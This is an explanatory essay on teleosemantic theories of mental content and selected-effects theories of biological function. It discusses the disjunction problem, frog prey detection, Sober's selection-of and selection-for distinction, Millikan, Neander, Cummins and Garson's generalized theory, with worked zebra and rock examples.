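# How causal histories could give rise to functions and to mental content: selectionist and teleosemantic accounts

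## What has to be explained when something is about something else?

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Beliefs, desires and perceptions have it, and so do sentences and maps. This sense of the word is different from doing something on purpose. Franz Brentano brought the term back into philosophy in 1874 to name the directedness of mental states. Teleosemantic theories explain intentionality at least partly in terms of functions, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Most defenders of these theories add that functions come from a history of selection. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske published early versions in the 1980s. If these theories are right, what a thought is about depends in part on events that happened before anyone had it.

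Suppose Joan believes there is a cat in the garden and wants the cat to come indoors. Each of these states has a content, which is what it represents, and the content determines when the state is true, accurate or satisfied. Her belief is true if there is a cat in the garden and false if there is not. Her desire is satisfied if the cat comes in. The belief and the desire are about those situations even if she is wrong about the cat or it never comes in. Most relations, such as kicking, can hold only between things that exist, but Joan can have a belief about a cat that does not exist.

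Naturalists in this debate hold that neither intentionality nor consciousness is among the basic ingredients of the world, so they must explain how intentionality arises from things that lack it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, shows why this looks hard. A thought about the moons of Saturn is an arrangement of neurones inside a skull on Earth, and it is not obvious how that arrangement could be about something so far away. Contents also bring a standard of correctness, since beliefs can be correct or incorrect in a way that a rock rolling downhill cannot. David Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is", and a naturalist who explains correctness by physical facts may seem to do just that. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), is that the standard is descriptive. To call Joan's belief about the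 garden false is to report a mismatch between the belief and the garden, and no command follows from it.

Some things get their content from interpretation. The marks "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" mean what they do because English speakers understand them in a certain way. But understanding a sentence seems to involve having a thought with the same content, and if that thought needs a further thought to interpret it, the explanation never ends. So some states must have original intentionality, meaning content that they don't get from other contentful states. Many philosophers locate it in consciousness. On their view, a conscious experience of a tree represents a tree by its very nature. Papineau rejects this because he thinks states with the same conscious properties could have represented something else, or nothing. Philosophers who are not already naturalists will want an argument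 for that claim, and merely offering teleosemantics as an alternative does not provide one.

### Two questions, and a fox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that a theory of content should answer: why a state counts as a representation at all, and why it has one content rather than another (why Joan's belief is about a cat, for example, and not a hedgehog). An answer to the second need not answer the first. A rule that paired every state of Joan's brain with some condition in the world might pair states of her liver with conditions just as easily, but nobody thinks her liver has beliefs. The literature is mostly about the second question, and the first is easy to overlook.

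The simplest naturalist proposal appeals to causes. Cats cause Joan's cat-beliefs, so perhaps that is why those beliefs are about cats. The crude causal theory turns this into a definition:

*A state of type R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F always causes the Rs that occur.*

Now imagine that a small fox crosses the garden at dusk, and Joan sees it and goes into R, the state that cats usually produce in her. We would ordinarily say that she has mistaken the fox for a cat. This is misrepresentation, meaning that her state represents things as they are not. The crude causal theory rules this out. Because a fox caused this R, cats do not cause every R. But *a cat or a small fox* is present whenever an R occurs, so by the theory's definition that is what R represents, and Joan's belief is true.

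Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1987, and it applies to more than foxes. If a garden gnome fools Joan tomorrow, the content expands to include gnomes. Each would-be mistake becomes another thing the state represents, so the theory leaves no room for error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content. The problem is serious because a state that is true whatever causes it does not seem to have a real truth condition, and many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything.

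Saying that R represents its most frequent cause does not obviously help, because a nervous animal might raise the alarm at clouds far more often than at eagles, and the alarm could still be an eagle alarm. A better proposal is that R represents whatever can cause it when conditions are right, but this requires saying which conditions are right. If they are the ones in which Joan takes only cats for cats, the definition presupposes the content it was meant to explain. The naturalist needs an independent way of distinguishing the right causes from the wrong ones.

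### What a frog will snap at

Joan is a complicated case because her beliefs depend on language, memory and many other beliefs, so philosophers have argued mostly about frogs. The example goes back to experiments by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) reports that a frog surrounded by motionless food will starve. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat.

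Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve to find out what the eye passes on to the brain. They moved objects about on the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog. One group of fibres fired when a small, dark object with a sharp edge moved into view, but not when the general lighting changed or when the straight edge of a large dark object went past. In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, and got no response. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but did not respond when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together.

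The experimenters were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". That name implies that the fibres' activity represents bugs, but the recordings show only which stimuli make the fibres fire. Later physiologists found that no single type of cell in the frog's retina responds specifically to prey, and that the brain combines the output of several types. "The frog's state" therefore means here whatever state of the visual system triggers the snap.

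More recent work confirms that frogs are easy to fool. In *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*, Yovanovich, Koskela and colleagues (2017) gave three common frogs a choice between printed dummies, each 0.5 by 1.5 cm, and jiggled them back and forth. The frogs hunted the dummies from the first trial. Even after 120 trials in which only a green choice earned a mealworm, they showed no preference for green over blue and mostly went for whichever dummy was darkest. The sample was small, though all three frogs showed the same pattern.

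In the philosophers' version, the dummy is a lead pellet, which the frog snaps up and swallows. Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, calls this a fairy-tale animal, and he has a point, because real frogs have a further check after the snap. In an experiment reported in *Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses*, 21 of 24 pond frogs attacked a rove beetle, but eight of the 21 let go within two seconds of touching it with their tongues. Allen adds that no scientific dispute depends on how the frog's neural signals are translated into English, so biology is unlikely to settle the matter for philosophers. The example is useful because it is simple. In a frog's normal surroundings, the small, dark, moving things it snaps at are usually food, but not always. Whether the frog's state represents food, flies, or merely something small, dark and moving is a question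 for later.

### Selection for and selection of

Natural selection is relevant here because frogs have ancestors. It requires three conditions, which Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population must vary, their offspring must inherit the variations, and the variations must affect how much their bearers reproduce.

Luque illustrates the conditions with a computer game. It begins with one blue ball and one red ball. In every generation each blue ball adds two copies of itself and each red ball adds one, so that after *n* generations there are 3ⁿ blue balls and 2ⁿ red ones, until space runs out. The blue share is

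3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 2ⁿ),

which starts at a half and reaches about 88 per cent after five generations, with 243 blue balls to 32 red. No ball ever dies. Selection is often pictured as a sieve that removes the unfit, but a difference in reproduction is enough.

Frogs plausibly meet the same conditions. Other things being equal, ancestors whose eyes guided them more reliably to food left more descendants, who inherited those eyes. But a frog that catches food by snapping at small, dark, moving things also does many other things, such as making a faint noise as its tongue goes out. All these traits may spread together. Saying which of them mattered requires a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984.

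Sober explained the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* with his young son's toy, in a passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). A closed cylinder holds a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking sends the smallest to the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are black. After the shaking, it is true that the small balls were selected and also true that the black balls were. But they fell because they were small. A small pink ball would have gone through the holes too, and a large black one would have stuck. There was therefore selection *of* black balls but selection *for* smallness. The toy illustrates only this distinction, since the balls do not reproduce.

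According to the definition in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010), there is selection for a trait T in a living population if and only if having T causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Selection of T requires only that organisms with T do better on average than organisms without it, for whatever reason. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If the two traits always occur together, there is selection of both, but presumably selection for pumping alone.

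Some critics deny that nature contains any such difference. Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), a blog post, attributes it to how observers describe things. In a book of the same year, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that a mindless process cannot tell apart two traits that always occur together. (Fodor later said that the book's real thesis was that there can be no *theory* of selection for traits.) Sober answers that the difference is an ordinary one between cause and correlation. An experimenter could stop some hearts from pumping but let them thump, muffle the thump of others but let them pump, and see which animals suffer. Geneticists similarly disable one of two genes that normally travel together. The experimenter has a mind, but the difference the experiment uncovers existed before anyone looked. This answer seems right. The post makes a better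 point about evidence. It is often hard to establish which trait made the difference in populations that died out long ago, and philosophers' claims about ancestral frogs are mostly reasonable guesses.

Selection for a trait is a causal matter, and the dispute over it is partly about laws. A causal law is a general regularity linking causes of one kind to effects of another. It names no particular place, time or individual, and it supports claims about what would have happened had things been different (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). Some causal laws are strict, and others hold only *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal).

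### From history to content

The proposed explanation starts with the frog's ancestors, whose visual systems had states of a certain type that led them to snap. The snaps often brought in food, and frogs with such states left more offspring for that reason. On the selected effects theory, which identifies a trait's function with the effect for which traits of its type were selected, this history gives the state a function. A trait can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer do so. If the content of the frog's state depends on its function, there is an independent standard of error, which the crude causal theory lacked, and some of the things that trigger the state will be the wrong things, however often they trigger it.

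One doubtful link in this chain is the step from function to content. Hearts have functions and can fail to perform them, but a failing heart does not misrepresent anything. An account of content based on functions therefore needs a special kind of function, and one may doubt that any kind is sufficient. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) examines Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's argument that teleosemantics explains a relation between cognitive states and the world that is poorer than content, and lacks the means to explain content itself.

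The link between content and behaviour is also doubtful. Everyone would say that Joan calls the cat because she believes it is in the garden. Yet defenders of teleosemantics generally accept that the states of two physical replicas can represent different things because their histories differ. In the same surroundings, the replicas would still move in the same way. The present state of the nerves and muscles seems to account for each movement, and no obvious causal law about nerves and muscles involves what a state is about. Allen distinguishes two roles that content might play. It might directly cause what an animal does from moment to moment, or it might help to explain how a certain signal came to trigger a certain movement. He thinks content could have the second role even if nobody can defend the claim that it has the first.

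## How can natural selection give a trait a function?

Biologists often explain why animals have a trait by citing something useful that the trait does. For example, the leading theory is that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, though nobody fully understands why. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson points out that this kind of explanation is puzzling. A zebra must have stripes before they can deter flies, so deterring flies is an effect of the stripes, and an effect cannot bring about its own cause.

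The puzzle goes away if we distinguish between generations. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, and partly for that reason those zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. This explains why living zebras have stripes. What stripes do today is not part of the explanation, so no effect has to come before its cause. Philosophers needed several attempts to turn this idea into a definition, and the best-known early one did not mention ancestors.

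### Wright's two clauses and a leaking hose

Larry Wright published his analysis in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, places it at the core of most later work. It has two clauses. The function of X is Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z results from X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there, so pumping is their function. A heart's thump may help a doctor diagnose disease, but thumping is not why hearts are there. Wright's main concern was this difference between a function and an accidental benefit. Earlier accounts had tied functions to an organism's goals, but an effect can serve a goal by accident.

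In the best-known counterexample from *Wright on functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse's reply to Wright, a scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He notices a leak in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have sealed it. Both clauses of Wright's analysis hold, yet nobody would say that the leak's function is to release gas. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. The small rock would wash away without the larger rock's weight, so on Wright's analysis the small rock's function is to hold up the larger one.

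Wright's use of the present tense is also a problem. A diseased heart that cannot pump does not produce pumping as a result, so under clause (b), pumping is not its function. But we call such a heart diseased because it should be pumping.

### Putting the effect in the past

Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions deals with both problems. ("Proper" here means "own", from the Latin *proprius*, and not "correct".) Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of the definition from her 1984 book. An item A has F as a direct proper function if it meets three requirements:

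1. A is a reproduction of earlier items, for example a copy, or a copy of a copy.
2. Some of those earlier items actually did F, in part because they had the properties that A has inherited from them.
3. A exists, as a matter of causal history, because they did F.

On Millikan's account, neither the leak nor the rock in the stream has a function, because neither is a copy of earlier leaks or rocks. The diseased heart does have one, whatever it can do now, because it comes from a line of hearts that pumped and exists partly because they did. Hearts do not copy themselves directly, but their pumping helped to spread the genes that build them. Body organs are the easy cases, but Millikan also allows other items to derive functions from the devices that produce them.

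Karen Neander's definition, from a paper of 1991 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is narrower. She offers it for physiology, and it refers explicitly to genes. Suppose X is an item in an organism O, such as the heart in a particular zebra. A function of X is to do whatever meets these conditions:

- Items of X's type did it. The verb is in the past tense, so X itself need not be able to do it.
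- It contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies that its relatives carry.
- It caused natural selection to favour the genotype that X expresses, meaning the genes behind the trait.

The hose has no ancestors and no genotype, so the definition does not apply to it. The last condition also excludes by-products such as thumping. Millikan's rough version is less explicit about this, though Godfrey-Smith reads her full account as requiring selection. Buller likewise thinks both writers are abbreviating a theory that requires selection when they give shorter formulas that mention only the past effects of inherited traits.

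Millikan and Neander disagree about what kind of definition they are giving. Boorse and others had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that hers is a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O. People could recognise water long before they knew its chemistry, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what makes it one. Neander (1991) defends conceptual analysis and thinks Millikan was wrong to rest the theory on rejecting it. Millikan's answer seems to meet the objection about Harvey, because a theory of what functions are need not describe what people have in mind when they talk about them.

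### A variant that spreads

A numerical example shows how much work the past effect does. Imagine a large population of stripeless zebras, 1 per cent of which carry a new heritable variant that gives them stripes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each zebra has one parent and always resembles it. Flies trouble the striped zebras less, so they leave 1.05 offspring for every 1.00 that the others leave. If *p* is the striped share in one generation, the share in the next is

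p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + 1 − p).

It is easier to follow the odds, meaning the striped share divided by the stripeless share. These grow by the same factor every generation:

p′ / (1 − p′) = 1.05 × p / (1 − p).

The odds start at 1 to 99, so after *n* generations they are 1.05ⁿ/99. They become even when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94.2. An advantage of only 5 per cent per generation is therefore enough to take striped zebras from 1 per cent of the population to 51 per cent in 95 generations.

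If the stripes looked the same but flies landed on them as readily as on plain coats, both kinds of zebra would leave 1.00 offspring, and the striped share would still be 1 per cent after 95 generations. In a real population the share would drift up and down by chance, and a variant that starts at 1 per cent and makes no difference to reproduction has about a 1 per cent chance of taking over that way. But nothing the stripes did would explain such a takeover, so it would not give them a function.

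Now suppose that stripes deter flies again, and that the same gene also darkens the hooves, which neither helps nor harms a zebra. Dark hooves spread exactly as fast as stripes, from 1 per cent to 51 per cent in 95 generations. They gain no function, because a zebra with dark hooves but no stripes would have no advantage, and a striped zebra with pale hooves would lose nothing. In Sober's terms, there is selection of dark hooves but selection for deterring flies.

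In *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, Rama (2025) quotes Marc Artiga's definition of function. To the three usual conditions for natural selection, Artiga adds that the effect must have helped to cause the difference in reproduction. If dark hooves also leave slightly darker prints, that effect meets every condition except the added one, so it is not a function under this definition.

Under natural selection, then, whether a trait spreads depends on the effects of its earlier instances. Selection has no foresight, so the first striped zebra could not have got its stripes through selection for their effects. On this theory, its stripes did not yet have a function, even if they kept flies off.

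An effect need not be a function even if it helps every generation. Godfrey-Smith describes fruit flies that develop faster in the heat and so end up smaller as adults. Flies need larger bodies in dry air, to avoid losing too much moisture. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also the humid ones, so the flies are larger in the dry places, where they need to be. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism makes flies smaller where they need to be larger. Godfrey-Smith denies that the metabolism has the function of adjusting body size, even in the Middle Eastern population. It responds to heat this way as an inevitable result of how the flies are built, not because the response helped them.

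García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object that some versions of the theory cannot exclude by-products. Heart muscle is red, and animals inherit its colour as reliably as its ability to pump. If inheritance were enough, being red would be a function of the heart. García-Valdecasas and Deacon direct this objection only at versions that leave out selection for an effect, and it succeeds against those. Neander's definition avoids the objection because it requires the effect to have caused the selection.

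Their further objection applies to every version. A trait has to benefit organisms before selection can preserve it, so they argue that the benefit, not the selection, makes an effect a function. The benefit does come first, and many people will find it odd to deny that the first striped zebra's stripes had a function. But if present benefit determined functions, a heart that had stopped pumping would no longer have the function of pumping, and it would be hard to say what had gone wrong with it.

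### How a trait can fail at its function

Garson explains malfunction by distinguishing whether a trait has a function, and which one, from whether it can perform that function. The first depends on the trait's history and the second on its present condition. A blocked heart can therefore have the function of pumping, because of its history, even though it cannot pump now. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depends on history.

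Millikan argues that a trait's function depends on its history. A function can't be just what a trait usually does, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, yet attracting a mate is still what they are for. If a function is instead what a trait does under normal conditions, Millikan concludes that those must be something like the conditions in which the trait's activity helped the animal's ancestors to survive. They can't be the average conditions in which a species lives. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would change, but this would not give the remaining mouse any new purposes. Nor can they be the best possible conditions, because for a mouse those would include a world without cats.

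Paul Sheldon Davies, who doubts that biology needs a notion of malfunction, has argued that the historical theory cannot supply one. Selection favoured hearts that pump. If the relevant type is *hearts that pump*, a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the type, so it lacks the type's function and cannot malfunction. The reply is to classify hearts by descent. A malformed heart is a heart because it develops from inherited genes, in an inherited way, as part of a line of hearts that goes back to ones that pumped. This seems to me adequate for most organs, though it relies heavily on biologists' ability to sort body parts by descent without first asking what they are for.

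### Penguin flippers and ostrich wings

Past selection for an effect is not enough to give a trait that function today. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that helped distant ancestors to fly, but flippers are not for flying, so a penguin's inability to fly is not a malfunction. An emu's tiny wings have also lost the function of flight.

Most defenders therefore look to recent selection. On the "modern history" view of Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. This also fits the distinction biologists often draw between an evolutionary explanation of a trait, which covers how it first became established, and a functional one, which Godfrey-Smith takes to be about its recent maintenance. Feathers probably spread among dinosaurs because they kept the animals warm, and only later because they helped with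 flight. An ostrich's wings now help it balance and display, and if selection has recently maintained them for those effects, those are their functions.

Selection can keep maintaining a trait after it has become universal. Suppose all the zebras in the example have come to have stripes, but a mutation leaves one newborn in 100,000 without them. As long as stripes bring the same 5 per cent advantage, stripeless zebras settle at about one in 5,000. If the flies disappeared, stripes would lose that advantage and stripeless zebras would slowly become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Peter Schwartz's proposal that when no such variants arise, and selection therefore has nothing to act on, a trait keeps its function if it continues to be useful.

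Griffiths suggests that selection counts as recent if it falls within a period long enough for the trait to have shrunk or decayed had it contributed nothing to fitness. The length of this period differs between traits and has no sharp boundary, so a vestigial wing probably loses its function gradually over many generations. I see no reason to expect a sharper boundary from a gradual process.

### What selection explains about one zebra

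Selection explains why most zebras in the example have stripes, but Sober argued in 1984 that it does not explain why a particular zebra has them. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any one child can, because that depends on how the child learned. Similarly, Sober thought, a particular zebra has stripes because of its parents' genes and its own development.

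Neander disagreed, because selection happens only once in the classroom, whereas natural selection is cumulative and affects which variants appear later. Suppose better stripes require a second mutation, which appears in one in a million births to zebras that already have plain stripes. With 10,000 births in each generation, the second mutation will appear about once in 10,000 generations if 1 per cent of births are to striped mothers, and about once in 100 generations if all of them are. Selection makes the later step much more likely by making the earlier one common, and a complicated organ such as an eye needs a great many steps.

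This shows that selection helps to explain why complex traits arise at all. It is less clear whether selection explains why a given individual has them. A defender of Sober can say that a zebra with different parents would have been a different zebra. If so, selection among its ancestors affected whether the zebra would exist, but did not give stripes to an animal that would otherwise have been plain. The answer seems to depend on what makes an individual the one it is, which biology doesn't settle.

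Sober's more modest view is enough for the selected effects theory. Rama notes that the theory's defenders usually take functions to explain why a trait persists, not why it first arose. Garson requires even less, only that a function help explain why the trait is present in the population at all. He has good reason not to require that most members have the trait. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a species of wading bird, look like females. Selection may keep such a form rare, but its unusual features still have functions.

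### Functions as roles in a system

The main rival account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, defines a part's function as its contribution to what a larger system can do, regardless of how the part came to be there. Cummins challenged the assumption that we assign functions to explain why things are there. He thought that scientists usually assign them to explain how a complicated system does something, by breaking the system's capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts. On this account, the heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump, because pumping helps to explain how the system carries oxygen around the body.

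This describes a great deal of physiology, where researchers can spend whole careers on how an organ works without asking how it evolved. The difficulty is that it finds functions almost everywhere. Clouds contribute to the water cycle by making rain, so making rain is their function in that system, but Millikan denies that clouds have a purpose. Cummins's defenders add conditions, for instance that the system must have a hierarchy of organised parts. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, argues that these are not enough to stop nearly any effect in a slightly complex system from counting. (He is no friend of the historical theory either, and thinks it ties function too closely to origin.)

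Ordinary usage suggests a distinction between functioning as something and having that function. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, reports that the stuffed moose head in his study functions as a hat rack, although it is really a decoration, while holding hats is the function of his hat rack. Millikan thinks Cummins has given a good account of what it is to function *as* something. But she doubts that his account can explain how a diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, since something that cannot pump does not function as a pump.

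Godfrey-Smith thinks Cummins's account can make some sense of malfunction. If most hearts contribute to circulation by pumping and one cannot, that one is malfunctioning by comparison with the rest. This works for a rare defect, but if a disease damaged nearly every heart in a species, the few that still pumped would be the abnormal ones. A Cummins-style theorist could compare the damaged hearts with earlier ones, but the account would then depend on history. Some who favour Cummins's approach accept that the pumping hearts would be abnormal, because they treat abnormal functioning as whatever is statistically unusual. Others say that biology can do without the concept of malfunction.

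Godfrey-Smith concludes that both kinds of function are real, because they belong to different explanations. Saying that the function of myelin, the sheath around some nerve fibres, is to speed up signals might explain why the myelin is there, or how the brain does what it does. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, is less willing to accept Cummins's account of function for physiology. She argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal function, since they describe how a healthy body works and not how a particular body happens to be working. That seems right about medicine at least, where a description of what a failing heart actually contributes would leave out that it is failing. Theories that ground functions in something other than selection or causal roles raise separate questions, which matter most for creatures with no history.

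### Should biology give up functions?

Some philosophers of biology have recently argued that the word "function" does more harm than good. Biologists use it to mean what a part does, its role in a system, the effect that explains its selection, or its present advantage, and these senses are easy to confuse. In 2012 the ENCODE project, which catalogued biochemical activity across the human genome, reported potential functional elements covering 80.4 per cent of it. Newspapers announced that most of our DNA was not junk. But DNA can be biochemically active without doing anything for the organism, and most estimates of the share that selection has conserved are around 8 or 9 per cent.

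The critics also think that talk of functions carries over ideas from when people believed that someone had designed organisms. A variant of a gene called SLC24A5 lightens the skin, and it spread quickly in Europe, most likely because it helped people make vitamin D in weak sunlight. That explanation seems complete. Adding that the gene's function is to make vitamin D suggests that it exists only for that purpose, and even that people without the variant have something wrong with them. Biologists could say "role", "advantage" or "selected effect" instead without losing anything.

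The selected effects theory does not support the insulting suggestion that people in East Asia who lack the European variant have a defective copy of it, because a gene can malfunction only by failing to do what its own ancestors were selected for. A harder example is flat feet, which once exempted men from military service. If the exemption let flat-footed men have more children, and their sons inherited the trait, then keeping men out of the army might count as a function of flat feet. Defenders of the theory can accept this result or require selection over a longer period. Neither answer is entirely satisfying, but one odd case is not much of a reason to abandon a theory that works well for hearts and wings.

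Garson agrees that biologists sometimes confuse different senses of "function", including when they estimate how much of the genome is functional. He proposes separating a minimal sense, which covers any activity that a structure makes possible, from the proper sense, which allows for side effects and malfunctions. He also argues that much of medicine would make no sense if body parts could not literally fail to do what they are supposed to do.

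For a theory of mental content, the word "function" matters much less than the history. The critics accept that some traits spread because of what they did, so a philosopher could say "selected effect" instead and the theory would be the same. The critics' more serious objection is that selection acts on whole organisms, whose parts affect survival together, so a trait may have no single effect that explains its success. Neander's definition allows for this, since it covers "the/a" function of a trait and a trait can have several. But the more the parts' contributions depend on one another, the harder it will be to say which effects a trait is for.

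## Which other processes can give something a function?

In the zebra example, stripes took 95 generations to reach half the population. Joan can learn to recognise her neighbour's new cat in an afternoon. If the state she goes into when she sees that cat has its own function, natural selection has not had time to produce it. Reading raises the same difficulty. People have been writing for only a few thousand years, yet practised readers recognise printed words without effort. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, points to evidence that this ability comes from a process of selection inside the reader's brain.

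Some philosophers have suggested that evolution supplied a stock of simple representations and that people build the rest from them. This may explain some thoughts, but it is hard to see which inherited parts would make up a thought about postmodernism, one of Garson's examples of something no distant ancestor encountered.

In natural selection, whether a type of item persists or spreads depends on what earlier items of that type did. Some processes within a single lifetime seem to depend on past effects in the same way, so they may also be able to give things functions.

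### Cries, crabs and kittens

Learning by trial and error is the most familiar case. Suppose an infant tries several cries, and she comes to use a piercing one more because it brings her father most often. The cries vary, and the disposition to cry piercingly lasts because piercing cries brought her father. This explains why she cries as she does, and a cry can fail at its function if her father is out. Millikan accepts that such learning creates functions, because she regards each new performance as a copy of earlier ones. Garson suspects that nothing is copied and that one disposition outlasts the others. Not all learning works this way, since a child can imitate her brother without trying alternatives.

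Selection may also act on synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, discusses Garson's example of an octopus with a neuron that fires when a crab appears. The neuron has two synapses, one leading to attack and the other to retreat, and at first they are equally strong. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt. The pain weakens the attack synapse, so the octopus will probably retreat from the next crab. Garson concludes that the retreat synapse has the function of causing retreat, because causing retreat is why it outlasted the attack synapse.

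This conclusion requires another step in the story. When the attack synapse weakens, the retreat synapse has not yet caused any retreat, so it survives because of the harm the attack synapse caused, not because of its own effects. To get a function from its own past effects, it must have caused some retreats that then helped to preserve it. This could happen over a longer series of encounters with crabs.

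Experiments on kittens provide evidence that synapses compete. Most neurons in one layer of a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed that if one of a newborn kitten's eyes is covered, most of these neurons come to respond only to the open eye within a few months. They do not recover when the covered eye is opened. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered keep neurons that respond to both. The active synapses seem to displace the idle ones. Similarly, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre in a newborn rat, but only one does two weeks later.

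Garson says that a surviving synapse in the kitten has the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that the more active synapse survives, and a synapse could be active without carrying anything useful. In the octopus, by contrast, what happens to a synapse depends on the results of the animal's behaviour.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's wiring comes from such competition. Garson thinks the sceptics picture the brain pruning a single early surplus of synapses, whereas defenders of neural selection picture repeated rounds of growth and loss. He also accepts that some changes in the brain are not selection. According to Hebb's rule, if one neuron often activates another, the two become more likely to fire together in future. Garson denies that this rule alone creates new functions, because one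 synapse can gain without another losing out. The process does seem sensitive to effects, since the connection grows stronger because of what it did, but Garson also requires a population in which some items do better than others.

### Does a function require copying?

Synapses do not have offspring, so on the traditional theory they can't get functions of their own merely by outlasting their rivals. Garson's generalized selected effects theory removes this restriction:

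*A function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population.*

Differential reproduction means leaving more copies than the alternatives do, and differential retention means lasting longer than they do.

Garson's main argument starts from the reasons for accepting the traditional theory, and does not depend on how closely synapses resemble zebras. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents, helps to explain why traits are there and allows for malfunction. A history of retention does all of this too. If these are the reasons for accepting the theory, he argues, requiring copying is arbitrary.

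Roloff objects that retention explains something different. When striped zebras breed, stripes can spread, but when synapses last, none of them multiplies and the population can only shrink. An individual that lasts also keeps nearly all its properties, so selection preserves the whole individual rather than a particular trait. Roloff concludes that functions based on persistence are borderline cases at best. This difference does not defeat the parity argument, because an explanation of why a synapse has survived is still an explanation of why it is there. In one respect, retention explains more than natural selection does, because it accounts for the survival of a particular synapse, whereas on Sober's view natural selection does not explain why a particular zebra has stripes.

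Without the copying requirement, the theory might also apply to parts of ecosystems. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, argue that this version avoids some of the objections to applying the traditional theory to ecology.

### The trouble with rocks

If lasting longer can create functions, there may be far too many of them. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach sooner than the hard ones, so the hard rocks last longer because they are hard. But biologists do not say that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it crumbles. Garson thinks this matters because a theory of functions should attribute them to broadly the same things that biologists do.

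His reply relies on the words "in a population". The members of a population must affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, or at least of lasting. The rocks scattered on the beach are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others.

Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that rub together in the waves, so that the harder ones help to wear down the softer ones. These rocks do affect one another. In response, Garson borrowed a measure of linkage from the philosopher John Matthewson:

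linkage = pairs that affect each other / all possible pairs.

A group of *n* things contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. For ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one, that makes 45. Only 18 of these pairs touch, so the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. When several synapses compete for one muscle fibre, one synapse's success means failure for all the others, and the linkage is close to 1. Garson considers requiring a linkage well above 0.5 for a group to count as a population, but he admits that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Alternatively, being a population could be a matter of degree, and then having a function would be too.

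This measure fails if the example is changed slightly. Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch have a linkage of 1. Peter Schulte imagines a rockfall in which the rocks keep colliding as they roll down a mountain. In a review that shares the title of Garson's book, *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, Conley (2020) imagines shaking the rocks in a container until almost every rock has collided with almost every other. In this rock tumbler, the soft rocks turn to dust and the hard ones remain, just as on the beach.

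Conley suspects that the restriction to things that reproduce was not arbitrary. Reproductive relationships may be part of what makes a group a population, which would explain why biologists do not treat two competing species as one population. Garson answers that the traditional theory also has troublesome cases. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common, but this does not give smoothness a function. These cases show that copying is not enough to give something a function, but it may still be necessary, as Conley suggests.

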